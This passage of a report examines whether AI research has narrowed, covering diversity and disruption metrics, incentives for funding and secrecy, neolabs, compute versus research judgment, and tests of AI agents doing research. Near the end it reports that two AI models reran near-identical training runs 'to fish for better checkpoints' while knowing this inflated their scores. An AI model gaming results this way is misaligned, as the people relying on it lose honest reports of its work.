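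By most of their measures, diversity rose strongly after 2012 and stopped rising in 2017. The pattern was much the same when they drew 1,000 papers from each year, so growth in the number of papers does not explain it. Lu and colleagues did not make this check, and the result strengthens the case that something changed around 2017. But AI research also became more varied during the first five years of the deep learning boom, so a breakthrough can evidently widen a field before narrowing it. The data end more than two years before ChatGPT, so they cannot show how language models affected diversity after its release.

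Klinger and colleagues also found that papers with company authors covered a narrower range of topics than other papers. But when they compared individual organisations and allowed for the number of papers each had published, only 5 of their 18 estimates showed a statistically clear gap. Some of the narrowest organisations were universities, including MIT and Stanford, although these estimates are imprecise.

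Other researchers have tried to measure whether papers change the direction of their field. They often use the disruption index, which depends on how later papers cite a given paper and the works in its reference list:

D = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and R is the number that cite the references but not the paper. If F is 6, B is 2 and R is 12, the index is 0.2. A high value suggests that the paper replaced the work it built on, because later researchers no longer felt they needed to cite that work.

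Johan Chu and James Evans used this index in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (2021), a study of 90 million papers in 241 subjects. Evans also co-wrote the 2026 paper on exhaustion, so the two studies are not fully independent. Chu and Evans found that the ranking of the most-cited papers changes less from year to year in larger fields. In a field with 1,000 papers a year, the ranking of the 50 most-cited papers has a correlation of only 0.25 with the next year's ranking, compared with 0.74 in a field with 100,000 papers a year. They also estimated what percentage of new papers rank among the most disruptive 5% of all papers. The last column of the table multiplies these percentages by the size of the field.

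| Papers in the field per year | Share that are highly disruptive | Number that are highly disruptive |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8.8% | 88 |
| 10,000 | 3.6% | 360 |
| 100,000 | 0.6% | 600 |

As a field grows, the number of important papers still rises, but their share falls steeply. Each additional paper adds much less, and readers have more trouble finding the important ones. Chu and Evans think overloaded readers and reviewers fall back on work they already know, and that many new ideas arriving at once prevent any one from gaining attention. They acknowledge that their analysis cannot rule out other causes, such as fields settling down as they mature.

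Researchers have long disputed the index itself. In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in Nature that papers and patents had become less disruptive over several decades. Holst, Algaba and colleagues objected in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024) that the finding depended on papers with no recorded references. For such a paper B and R are both 0, so a single citation gives it the maximum score of 1. A software bug had left 972,161 papers with this score out of a chart in the original article, but the analysis still included them. Without them, the decline in papers' disruptiveness almost disappeared. The critics also checked 100 of the papers recorded as having no references and found that 93 did have them.

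Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, replied that a fifth of the works they could check in the critics' data were not research, including 456 *For Dummies* guides and the *Captain Underpants* children's books. They also used the critics' own statistical model and found that the index for papers still fell by 0.082 between 1945 and 2010, nearly as much as the difference between an average paper and one that won a Nobel Prize. Nature published both sides on 12 August 2026, according to INSEAD, the business school where Park works. By then the critics had softened their title, which their university, VUB (2026), gives as "Dataset artefacts can partially drive the measured decline in disruption".

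Some decline probably remains after these corrections, but it need not mean that research has become less original. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, point to the growth in citations. When authors cite more works, R tends to rise, which lowers the index however original the research is. Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, reject the index entirely as a measure of innovation. Even if the index does measure innovation, it offers little support for the idea that AI research has run out of new ideas, since Park and colleagues note that several studies found disruptiveness rising in AI.

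A newer measure gives a similar result. It uses the citation network to score how far the research a paper builds on is from the research that later builds on the paper. Huang (2026), in *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, applied it to ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2025 and judged the trend essentially flat. The yearly average was highest in 2017, at 0.823, and lowest in 2024, at 0.747, a fairly large gap compared with the usual differences between papers. But ICLR received only 489 submissions in 2017, and the papers from 2024 have had little time to influence others.

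Progress need not slow even if each researcher now contributes fewer ideas. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) treat growth as the number of researchers multiplied by their average productivity. They found that keeping up the regular doubling of computer chip density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Each researcher's productivity had fallen, but companies kept up the pace by employing more people. AI could likewise be improving faster overall while each researcher contributes less. These figures do not show why productivity fell. The easiest ideas may have been used up, or too many people may have been looking in the same place.

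### Reviewers, benchmarks and careers

A wide variety of ideas helps little if the unusual ones rarely get published or tested. Of the likely filters, these researchers have directly measured only peer review. In 2014, two committees at NeurIPS, another leading conference, independently judged the same 166 submissions and disagreed on 25.9% of them, as Huang recounts. If each committee had accepted a quarter of the papers at random, they would have disagreed on 37.5%. Luck clearly plays a large part in these decisions, but luck alone does not narrow a field, because it affects unusual and conventional papers equally. Peer review would narrow the field only if reviewers shared a preference for familiar work.

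Huang found some signs of such a preference. Reviewers scored papers on fashionable topics, such as generating video from text, high relative to their later influence, and papers on quantum machine learning low. Across all topics, review scores had almost no correlation with later influence. However, the measure of influence is too unreliable to settle the matter. When Huang recalculated it with a different computing procedure, the new ranking of papers had a slightly negative correlation with the original one, and reviewers can hardly be expected to predict such an unstable ranking. The measure also puts several papers on diffusion models that Huang considers important near the bottom, so reviewers may be right to rate diffusion papers more highly than the measure does. Finally, 71.2% of rejected papers never appeared anywhere else, so nobody can know what influence they might have had.

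Lu and colleagues worry about a recent reform that requires researchers who submit more papers to review more. They tested it in a simulation with 100 scientists, of whom 5 submit about 20 papers per round and the other 95 submit about 2. Every paper is a point on a map of topics. Three reviewers mark it down for being far from its author's expertise and from their own tastes, and the best-scoring quarter are accepted. The scientists then move toward the topics where they have succeeded.

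A scientist's chance of being picked as a reviewer is proportional to 1 + ρ × k, where k is the number of papers the scientist has submitted and ρ is the strength of the reform. It also depends on how close the scientist's tastes are to the paper. If we ignore taste, the five prolific scientists do 5% of the reviewing when ρ is 0, about 31% when it is 3 and about 34% when it is 15. As their share grows, the accepted papers cluster around their tastes.

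The simulation shows how a reasonable rule could narrow a field, but its assumptions make that result likely. The five prolific scientists start with very similar interests, and the penalty for not matching a reviewer's taste is 7.5 times as strong as the penalty for straying from the author's expertise. Lu and colleagues present the simulation as an illustration, not a prediction.

Benchmarks, the shared tests researchers use to compare methods, could also put new ideas at a disadvantage. Suppose a mature method scores 80 points, 10 of which come from years of small adjustments. A new method scores 75 at first and would reach 85 with similar adjustments. If reviewers reject it for scoring below 80, nobody may ever make the adjustments it needs. Klinger and colleagues argue that pressure for record results and hardware suited to existing methods both favor the dominant approach, but do not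 measure either effect.

A few cases are consistent with this, such as the neglect of stochastic gradient descent for transformers. But poorly tuned baselines can also make a new method look better than it is, as happened with diffusion language models, and a handful of cases is not enough to tell which mistake is more common.

Career risk is also a plausible explanation, because an idea can be worth trying for the field but too risky for one student. Suppose ten promising ideas each have a 10% chance of working. If ten doctoral students each tried one, the chance of at least one success would be about 65%, which might be well worth it for the field. But each student would have a 90% chance of failing, and a student who needs several papers to get a job would be wise to choose something safer. Chu and Evans note that universities reward researchers for publishing many papers, and argue that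 authors in crowded fields have to tie their work to well-known papers to get noticed.

None of these studies measures how many ideas researchers abandon to protect their careers. The data on changes of field do not fit the career-pressure explanation especially well. If career pressure drove the moves to AI, young researchers without secure jobs should be the most likely to switch, but Lu and colleagues found that the probability of switching peaks about three decades after a person's first paper. Career pressure may still affect young researchers' choice of a first field, which the team did not count as a switch.

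## How do funding and company incentives decide which ideas are tested?

Companies, with far more money at stake, face much the same choice as the cautious student: they can use their chips to enlarge a method that already works or let researchers look for a different one. Managers can use scaling laws to estimate roughly how far loss will fall in a larger run, but nobody can give them a similar estimate for a search for a new method. Sutskever told Patel that this makes scaling "a very low-risk way of investing", whereas a company that invests in research can only tell its researchers to come up with something.

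### From safe investments to neglected ideas

Suppose a company has $100 million to spend. If it spends the money on scaling, it will almost certainly get an improvement worth $120 million. A research project at the same price has a 5% chance of producing a method worth $4 billion and otherwise produces nothing. The project is worth $200 million on average, so a company that could afford a hundred of them should prefer research. A company that can afford only one, and must show investors a better model next year, will probably choose scaling.

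Copying makes research even less attractive. If rivals adopt the new method and the company keeps only a quarter of its value, the project is worth $50 million to the company on average, half of what it costs. It would still be worth $200 million to the industry.

Scaling is low-risk mainly in a technical sense, since a lower loss did not save GPT-4.5 from disappointing people.

Money spent on one method also pays for chips, software and engineers that suit it, an effect Hooker called a hardware lottery. If engineers have tuned the established method to reach 40% of a chip's peak speed and a new method reaches only 20%, each operation costs twice as much with the new one. The obstacle is smaller for rival methods that are also neural networks, because they need similar arithmetic. SSI relied mainly on Google's chips before it turned to Nvidia's, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia invests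 in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab*. The obstacle is much larger for a method that needs a different kind of chip.

A small test can then make a promising rival look like a failure. The table shows an invented case in which the reducible loss is 10/C^0.05 for the established method and 30/C^0.07 for the rival, where C is compute. The costs assume that a chip runs at a quarter of its peak speed and rents for $2.25 an hour. These figures are within the ranges used in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026).

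| Operations | Cost of one run | Loss above the floor, established method | Loss above the floor, rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | $250 | 1.00 | 1.19 |
| 10^22 | $25,000 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| 10^24 | $2.5 million | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 10^26 | $250 million | 0.50 | 0.45 |

A team that stops at $25,000 finds the rival 9% worse and may drop it, even though the rival would be 9% better at $250 million. But the team could also notice that the gap had shrunk from 19% to 9% as its tests grew, and predict that the rival would eventually overtake. A small budget therefore need not rule out a good idea, provided that the team tests several sizes and somebody trusts the prediction enough to pay for a larger run.

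If everyone stops working on a rival method, people will judge the whole field by the established one. In the ImageNet contest for image recognition, the winner's error rate was 28% in 2010 and 26% in 2011, when the leading programs used image features designed by experts. Anyone looking only at those results could have concluded that computer vision was nearing a limit. AlexNet, a neural network, cut the error to about 15% in 2012. The case shows how a field can look stuck, but it doesn't show that investors were to blame, because limited hardware had held neural networks back more than a lack of funding had.

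Some researchers blame investors for narrowing research. Llion Jones, who co-wrote the 2017 transformer paper and later co-founded the Tokyo company Sakana AI, said at the TED AI conference in October 2025 that he was sick of transformers and would spend much less time on them. He argued that the increase in funding has led investors to press for returns and researchers to choose safe projects for fear that a competitor will publish first. He recalled that the transformer grew out of lunch conversations and whiteboard sketches at Google, without pressure from management. He also warned that researchers may be refining transformers just as their predecessors refined older networks that the transformer soon replaced.

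Jones has worked in both settings, so his account deserves some weight. But he runs a company that promotes itself as exploring other approaches, and his best example of free research happened at one of the world's largest companies. One person's account is also not enough to establish how many researchers feel this pressure or what they would try without it.

### Who can test an idea at full scale

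Nearly all the organisations that can afford the work in the lower rows of that table are companies. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the AI Index, counts 95 notable models from 2025. Companies built 87 (91.6%) by themselves and another five with universities. Universities built one on their own. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba together contributed 42.

Epoch AI chooses these models by hand, using criteria such as record performance, historical significance and citations. The count is therefore a better measure of who can build a leading system than of who has new ideas. A similar count would rank the university researchers in Montreal who helped add attention to translation networks in 2014 below a company that scaled up a transformer years later.

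OpenAI has far more computing power for research than academic groups do. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had computing capacity equivalent to 1.74 million H100 chips at the end of 2025, and that it used roughly half of its compute that year for research and training. Half of that capacity would be about 160 times the size of Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer with 5,448 comparable chips that opened at the University of Bristol in 2025, and 3,500 times the size of Stanford's Marlowe cluster, which has 248. Many academic groups share each of these machines.

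Universities still attract AI researchers. The number of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada rose by 22% between 2022 and 2024, and the additional graduates took academic jobs, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026). Universities also remain important where small models are enough. Most large AI models for science come from collaborations between sectors, and GPN-Star, a genomics model with 200 million parameters, outperformed one nearly 200 times larger. Academics can show that a better idea for genomics works, but they may have to persuade a company to test one for general-purpose language models.

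### What companies do with their compute

The argument about safe investments is open to dispute because companies don't spend nearly all of their research budgets on ever larger training runs. Denain and Wu estimate the share of three companies' spending on research and development compute that went to final training runs, the runs that produced the models the companies released.

| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final training runs |
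|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest paid for experiments, basic research, generating training data, and models that the companies never released. These shares are uncertain because Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs from the models' size and typical chip prices. Without its Hailuo video models, MiniMax's share would be about 12%. Experiments also account for a smaller share of the arithmetic than of the spending, because they leave chips idle more often than a final run does.

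OpenAI spent about nine dollars on other research and development compute for every dollar it spent on final training runs. That is a lot of exploration for a company said to be committed to a proven recipe. But outsiders can't tell how widely it explored, because these accounts don't separate experiments on the best mixture of training text from experiments on replacements for the transformer.

Serving customers can also take compute away from research. Sutskever made this argument when Patel asked how SSI could compete. He said rivals have much larger budgets but must also pay to run their products, employ engineers and salespeople, and research product features, and that they divide what remains among many projects. Patel replied that, by public estimates, OpenAI was spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone, more than the $3 billion SSI had raised in total.

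Anthropic's accounts have since weakened Sutskever's argument. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that the company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. At most 27% of that went to serving paying customers, down from 44% a year earlier, and at least $5.9 billion went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. Customers wanted more compute than Anthropic could offer, so the company gave up immediate revenue by keeping chips for research. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that commercial pressure always crowds out research, though much of that research presumably aims at the next version of Claude.

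### What companies keep secret

Large companies publish less than they used to, so it is hard to know whether they have neglected an idea. In 2020, about as many notable models were released with open training code as without any training code. In 2025, 80 of the 95 were released without any, and only four had open-source training code, according to Stanford HAI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the parameter count, amount of training data or training time for several of their largest models. The average score on an index of developers' transparency fell from 58 to 40 in a year (Lynch, 2026, *Inside the AI Index*). That index also covers matters such as risks and usage policies, so it is only a rough guide to how much research companies share.

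Companies also keep research papers secret. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun delaying strategically important papers on generative AI by six months, and one of its researchers told the newspaper they could not imagine Google publishing the transformer paper now. Google published that paper in 2017, which let OpenAI build GPT on the same design, so Google has good reason to be more careful, even though its caution is a loss for the field.

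When companies keep failed experiments secret, others repeat them. If five companies each spend $20 million testing the same unsuccessful idea, the industry spends $100 million to learn what one published $20 million test could have shown. Keeping successes secret slows everyone else down. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from knowing whether a company tried an alternative and rejected it or never thought of it.

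But secrecy can also make a risky project worth paying for. In the earlier example, the company kept a quarter of the value of a successful method, and the project lost money on average. If secrecy let it keep 60%, the project would be worth $120 million on average, as much as scaling. Denain and Wu point out that a competitor who learns what works can skip much of the costly experimentation. They cite Anthropic's statement that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. This is consistent with MiniMax spending a larger share on final runs, but Z.ai is also behind the leaders and its share is close to OpenAI's.

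### Investors in other methods

Large companies have funded some of the best-known alternatives. Google funded the development of the transformer when older networks dominated language research. LeCun developed his JEPA models at Meta for years before leaving to found AMI Labs. OpenAI let a team pursue reasoning while its main product was still a chatbot that answered immediately.

Investors have also funded new research companies, often called neolabs. The Economist counted 29 founded over two years, with a combined $23 billion. Singh reports from the same count that fewer than 35% had released a commercial product and only slightly more than half had published any code, so neolabs are not especially open either.

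Other counts differ because there is no agreed definition of a neolab. Radical Ventures, which invests in AI companies, counts more than 40, with $40 billion in funding over three years. A 2026 table by the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, published by GeekWire, totals about $30 billion for highly valued AI companies with little or nothing to sell. Ámbito's *Neolabs* reports a narrower count of $11.6 billion, which covers only the latest large funding rounds of ten companies.

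By any of these counts, researchers with unusual ideas can raise more money than any university could offer them. But these sums are small compared with investment in the rest of the industry. By Lynch's account, private investment in AI came to $344.7 billion in 2025, so the $23 billion raised by the 29 companies is less than 7% of one year's total. At its early 2026 rate, Anthropic would spend $23 billion on compute in about 15 months.

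The four companies in the table have very different aims.

| Company | Money raised | Approach | Public output |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSI | About $8 billion | Undisclosed; draws on neglected features of the brain | None |
| Thinking Machines Lab | $2 billion, plus an undisclosed sum from Nvidia | AI that customers can adapt | Tinker, a tool for adapting existing models |
| Flapping Airplanes | About $1.2 billion | Training and running models with less data and compute | No product |
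| AMI Labs | $1.03 billion | Predicting summaries of the world instead of words | No product |

Published figures for SSI's total funding range from $2 billion to $8 billion. The company raised $1 billion in September 2024, and The Decoder reported a further $2 billion in 2025, which gives the $3 billion that Sutskever mentioned to Patel that November. In July 2026 Nvidia invested a sum that neither company disclosed. Verdict's *Nvidia to invest billions in Ilya Sutskever's AI venture* cites Bloomberg's figure of $5 billion, which brings the total to The Economist's $8 billion. The Decoder gave about $2 billion for the money raised before Nvidia's investment, apparently leaving out the first round. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) gives a total of more than $7 billion, which may leave out the same $1 billion or may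 simply be cautious. The best estimate is $8 billion, but $5 billion of it rests on a press report.

SSI has little to show publicly for this money. It had released no notable models or papers when Nvidia invested, and it has yet to release its first model. Sutskever says that its research concerns overlooked aspects of how the human brain works. In November 2025 he told Patel that SSI had enough compute to convince itself and others that its approach was right. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reports that eight months later SSI was ready to scale up and expected Nvidia's money to increase its compute tenfold within a year. The two statements are compatible if small experiments convinced SSI and Nvidia, but nobody else has seen enough to be convinced.

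Flapping Airplanes is a more direct test of whether investors will finance an alternative to scaling. It raised $180 million in January 2026 and another $1 billion later that year to find ways to train models with less data and compute. AMI Labs raised its money in March, between those two rounds.

Thinking Machines is a new company, but its published work does not depend on a new kind of model. Tinker helps people adapt existing models. The company's $2 billion is therefore not support for neglected ideas, and the same is probably true of much of the $23 billion. Rivals can also stop a line of research by hiring the people who understand it, and Thinking Machines has had trouble keeping its staff. Fortune (2026) reported in January that several researchers were leaving, at least one for OpenAI, and took this as a sign of how hard it is for new labs to compete with established ones.

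Nvidia has invested in many of these companies. It contributed $800 million to one funding round for Reflection AI, and Palazzolo, in *Why Nvidia Keeps Backing Would-Be Competitors to OpenAI*, describes it as the investor driving most of the new labs. Nvidia gains whenever another company needs a lot of its chips, whichever method succeeds. According to Nvidia, its agreement with Thinking Machines covers at least a gigawatt of Nvidia systems, and the two companies will design training software for Nvidia's hardware. SSI and Nvidia also plan to develop future computing platforms together. Such deals make a new method more likely to reach full scale, but they also tie it to the dominant hardware. However, Nvidia also invested in Flapping Airplanes, so it doesn't only back methods that need more chips.

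Governments could pay for ideas that suit neither Nvidia nor the large AI companies, but the known sums are small. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set aside £42 million for Scaling Compute, a programme to find new kinds of hardware that could cut the cost of AI computing a thousandfold. That is well under 1% of what Anthropic spent on compute in six months. China's government funds are far larger. Lynch gives an estimate of $912 billion between 2000 and 2023, but that covers many industries, and there is no published figure for how much went to alternatives to current AI methods.

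### What the new companies would have to show

The neolabs will eventually provide some evidence on whether good ideas went without money. To show that one did, a neolab would need to outperform a leading model that had a similar amount of compute, using a different method that somebody had proposed earlier but could not get funded. An impressive model alone would not show this, because a talented team can also build one with ordinary methods. If SSI's researchers first thought of their method in 2025, the field had lacked the idea rather than the money. If the method works only with the new chips that Nvidia is providing, more funding in 2020 might not have helped.

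Failure would be harder to interpret. Suppose that all 29 companies were testing different ideas and each had a 5% chance of success. There would be a 77% chance that at least one succeeded, so it would be somewhat surprising if they all failed. If each had only a 2% chance, the chance of at least one success would be 44%, and complete failure would be more likely than not. In practice, several of the companies are pursuing similar ideas or no new ones, which makes complete failure even less informative. We would also learn nothing from it about ideas that investors turned down.

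An answer may take years. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, expects SSI to release a model that matches the leading ones around April 2031, with a range from late 2027 to 2039. It also expects SSI to have 0.29 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2028, about a seventh of what OpenAI had in 2025. It argues that investing in such companies makes sense mainly if AI will transform the world, but not for at least ten years and perhaps with different methods. An investor who expects current methods to transform the world sooner has little reason to fund alternatives, even good ones.

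## Is judgment about what to try scarcer than the computing power to try it?

A company developing language models needs both research judgment and experiment compute. Research judgment, also called research taste, is skill at choosing which ideas and experiments are worth trying. Experiment compute is the computing power used to test ideas, as opposed to training the final model or serving users. Without good judgment, a team can waste even a huge data center on pointless experiments, but it still needs chips to show that a good idea works. Which of the two is scarcer affects how much AI could speed up AI research, because a company can copy a capable model thousands of times but can't copy chips.

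### How far researchers can replace chips

Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma). Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply the standard formula to AI research:

F = (g × K^s + (1 − g) × L^s)^(1/s), with s = (σ − 1)/σ

F is the effective research effort, K is experiment compute, L is research labour, and g is the weight of compute. If σ is above 1, researchers can make up for a shortage of compute fairly well, for example by designing experiments more carefully. If σ is below 1, the scarcer input limits how much the other can contribute. If σ is 0, the company needs the two in fixed proportions, as a taxi firm needs a driver for each taxi on the road.

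Suppose a company doubles its research staff but gets no more chips. Let g be one half, and let both inputs start at 1. If σ is 2, then s is 0.5 and effort rises to (0.5 + 0.5 × √2)^2, or 1.46. If σ is 0.5, then s is −1 and effort rises to 1/(0.5 + 0.5/2), or 1.33. The two results are close after one doubling, but the gap grows quickly as the company adds more researchers.

| Researchers, relative to the start | Effort with easy substitution (σ = 2) | Effort with poor substitution (σ = 0.5) |
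|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.46 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 4.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 30 | 1.98 |

If researchers are a poor substitute for computing power, even a million times as many of them would not quite double research effort. AI agents also run on chips that could be running experiments, so *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* treats the compute that agents use as a possible bottleneck of its own.

More effort also brings less than proportionate progress. In Whitfill and Wu's model, methods improve at a rate proportional to A^φ × F^λ, where A is the quality of existing methods and F is research effort. The exponent λ is below 1 if people working in parallel duplicate one another's work, which *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calls "stepping on toes". If λ is 0.5, the 46% rise in effort speeds up progress by only 21%. The exponent φ describes whether ideas get easier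 or harder to find as methods improve. If σ is below 1 and the supply of chips is fixed, AI researchers can set off ever faster progress only if φ is above 1. Whitfill and Wu find such a high φ implausible, because human researchers alone could then set off ever faster progress.

In this formula, L is the amount of work people do, and no term represents the quality of their choices. If better choices make each experiment twice as useful, output doubles with the same chips and staff. A low σ therefore limits the value of extra people or agents, but not necessarily the value of better judgment.

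### Estimates from company data

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from how much compute OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek bought and how many people they hired up to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages in those years. The more easily compute can replace researchers, the more of it the companies should have bought per employee in response. They bought a great deal more, and the first version of the analysis gives σ = 2.58. At that value, when wages double relative to the price of compute, a company uses six times as much compute per employee.

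The second version assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the leading models, which keep growing. It measures compute by the number of such experiments a company could run, and gives σ = −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which implies that adding researchers is almost useless without running more of these large experiments.

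An invented example shows how the same purchases can support both answers. Suppose wages stay the same, the price of an arithmetic operation falls to a tenth, and leading models come to need 100 times as much compute. A company gives each researcher 100 times as much compute in response. If we measure compute in operations, it became 10 times cheaper and each researcher got 100 times as much, so σ is 2. If we measure it in full-size experiments, each experiment became 10 times as expensive and the company still bought the same number per researcher, so σ is 0.

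Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company's research compute was always one third of its training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds constant the number of full-size experiments each company could run, whatever they cost, which is the same pattern a σ near zero would produce. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this could make their second estimate badly wrong.

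The first estimate of σ also has problems. Calculating the price of compute differently lowers the estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, below the dividing line of 1, although the paper describes the result as qualitatively similar. The headcounts also include sales and operations staff, and 27 observations are too few to show whether σ is above or below 1.

More recent evidence from OpenAI suggests that its researchers are short of compute. For *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, the company asked its research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of the team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its people. If σ were 1, effort would be K^g × L^(1−g), and the two losses would be equally bad if g were 0.59, which gives compute somewhat more weight than people. But the trade was hypothetical, and answers from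 101 employees of one company aren't enough to generalize to the industry.

In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models because of their possible hacking abilities, which created something close to a natural experiment. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), the chips allocated to those models fell by about 59% the following week, while the allocation to other models rose by about 17% and made up for most of the drop. Researchers evidently had other experiments ready to run, since otherwise many of those chips would have stood idle. However, a company can have many experiments waiting and still lack the one it needs, and the figures don't show whether the work that replaced the Astra experiments was any good.

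### Does a new idea need the largest computers?

In his interview with Patel, Sutskever described two obstacles to research, having ideas and bringing them to life. The second takes engineering as well as compute. He gave AlexNet and the transformer as examples of ideas that needed few chips, and added that the reasoning behind o1 was arguably not the most compute-heavy thing in the world.

Patel, who had objected that the transformer won over the field only at larger scale, then asked how SSI, if it had 50 ideas, would know which was the next transformer and which was brittle without its rivals' compute. Sutskever defended SSI's research budget and said that a company doing something different doesn't need the maximum scale to prove it, but neither point explains how to choose among the 50 ideas.

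Suppose that one of the 50 ideas is good and the company can run only five large tests. If it picks ideas at random, it has a 10% chance of testing the good one. If its researchers can first rule out 40 of the bad ideas, the chance rises to 50%, the same as if it had run 25 large tests on ideas picked at random. Small tests can also shorten the list.

Small tests identify some good ideas better than others. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, the transformer already beat older networks by a wide margin at a tiny scale, so a small test would have given researchers reason to pursue it. A small test would have led them to reject the correction to the balance between model size and training text, because it saves almost no compute in small models. Sutskever's position fits ideas like the transformer, while Patel's worry applies to ideas like the correction.

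Sutskever accepts that having the largest computers helps a company build the best system, especially when all its rivals use the same approach. Companies using the same approach compete partly through small refinements, and a 3% improvement is hard to tell from luck in a small experiment. A very different method might have an advantage large enough to show up in a small experiment.

### Putting a number on judgment

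To predict how fast AI could improve itself, forecasters have to estimate the value of good judgment. The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario "AI 2027", treats judgment as a separate factor in its forecasting model. The model combines experiment compute with programming labour, in a formula much like the one above, to get the rate at which a company can run experiments. It then multiplies that rate by research taste, the average value a company gets from an experiment. The forecasters compare AI systems' taste with the range found among human researchers and estimate how quickly AI is moving up that range.

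The result depends heavily on how much researchers differ in taste. Suppose that taste follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and that "the best" means better than 999 out of 1,000 colleagues, or about 3.1 standard deviations above the median. The table shows how much an AI with taste two standard deviations above the median researcher's would raise output without extra chips.

| Value the best researcher gets from an experiment, relative to the median | Gain in output from the AI's judgment |
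|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.6 times |
| 4 times | 2.5 times |
| 10 times | 4.4 times |

Nobody knows which row is right. No company publishes a record of who chose each experiment and how useful it was, so forecasters rely on the opinions of a few researchers and on their own guesses. Even complete records would be hard to interpret. Companies give the most chips to people with a reputation for good judgment, which makes those people's choices look better, and some reputations rest on a single lucky project. Anyone forecasting superhuman researchers must also guess how the scale extends beyond the best humans.

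### Can AI supply the judgment?

A direct way to find out is to ask AI systems to invent something that researchers have recently invented. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes such a test by Epoch AI. The human invention was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a form of post-training in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, neither of which had seen the SDPO paper, for a new technique that would improve on a strong existing one. Each model had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access.

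On a generous reading, Sol's method produced 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. With equal training time, it produced 15% of the gain. The method's useful parts seem to come from earlier methods. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until chance gave them a better score. Their reasoning shows that they knew this would inflate the results, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". A research team that relied on such agents would have to check every result, which would use up the human time and computing power that automation is supposed to save.

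Newer models did better but had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO. Fable 5.1 also tried to build SDPO but gave up when its own version did badly in several experiments, much as human researchers once gave up on stochastic gradient descent for transformers. But the test is demanding, because Epoch AI picked SDPO after it had succeeded. Most human researchers given the same chips and an open-ended task would probably not have matched it either.

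In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on questions with no score to maximise. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 to pay for the model, and more for experiments. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other how to detect when new data differ from the data a model was built for. The papers' original authors graded the agents' work as conference reviewers would, giving one agent's paper a 2 and the other's a 1 on a scale of 1 to 6.

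The agents managed the engineering well, including hundreds of experiments. Kirgis and colleagues report that before the study, 9 of 11 collaborators had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. The agents also proposed directions much like those the authors had first considered, but abandoned the most ambitious ones after weak tests on small or artificial datasets. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five.

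AI reviewers repeatedly rejected the agents' drafts, for many of the reasons the human graders later gave. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but never rethought the experiments. Judgment was clearly scarcer than resources in this study. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, so a larger budget would not have helped them.

The study covers only two papers. The graders knew that an AI had written the work, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models.

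Two studies led by Chenglei Si at Stanford University make a fairer comparison, because people and AI worked under similar conditions. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), experts in language processing and an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote research proposals. Other experts, without knowing which were which, rated the AI's proposals as more novel and slightly less feasible. For *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), the team then randomly assigned proposals to 43 researchers, who each spent more than 100 hours carrying one out. When reviewers judged the resulting papers, scores fell much further for the AI's ideas than for the human ones, and the AI's lead disappeared.

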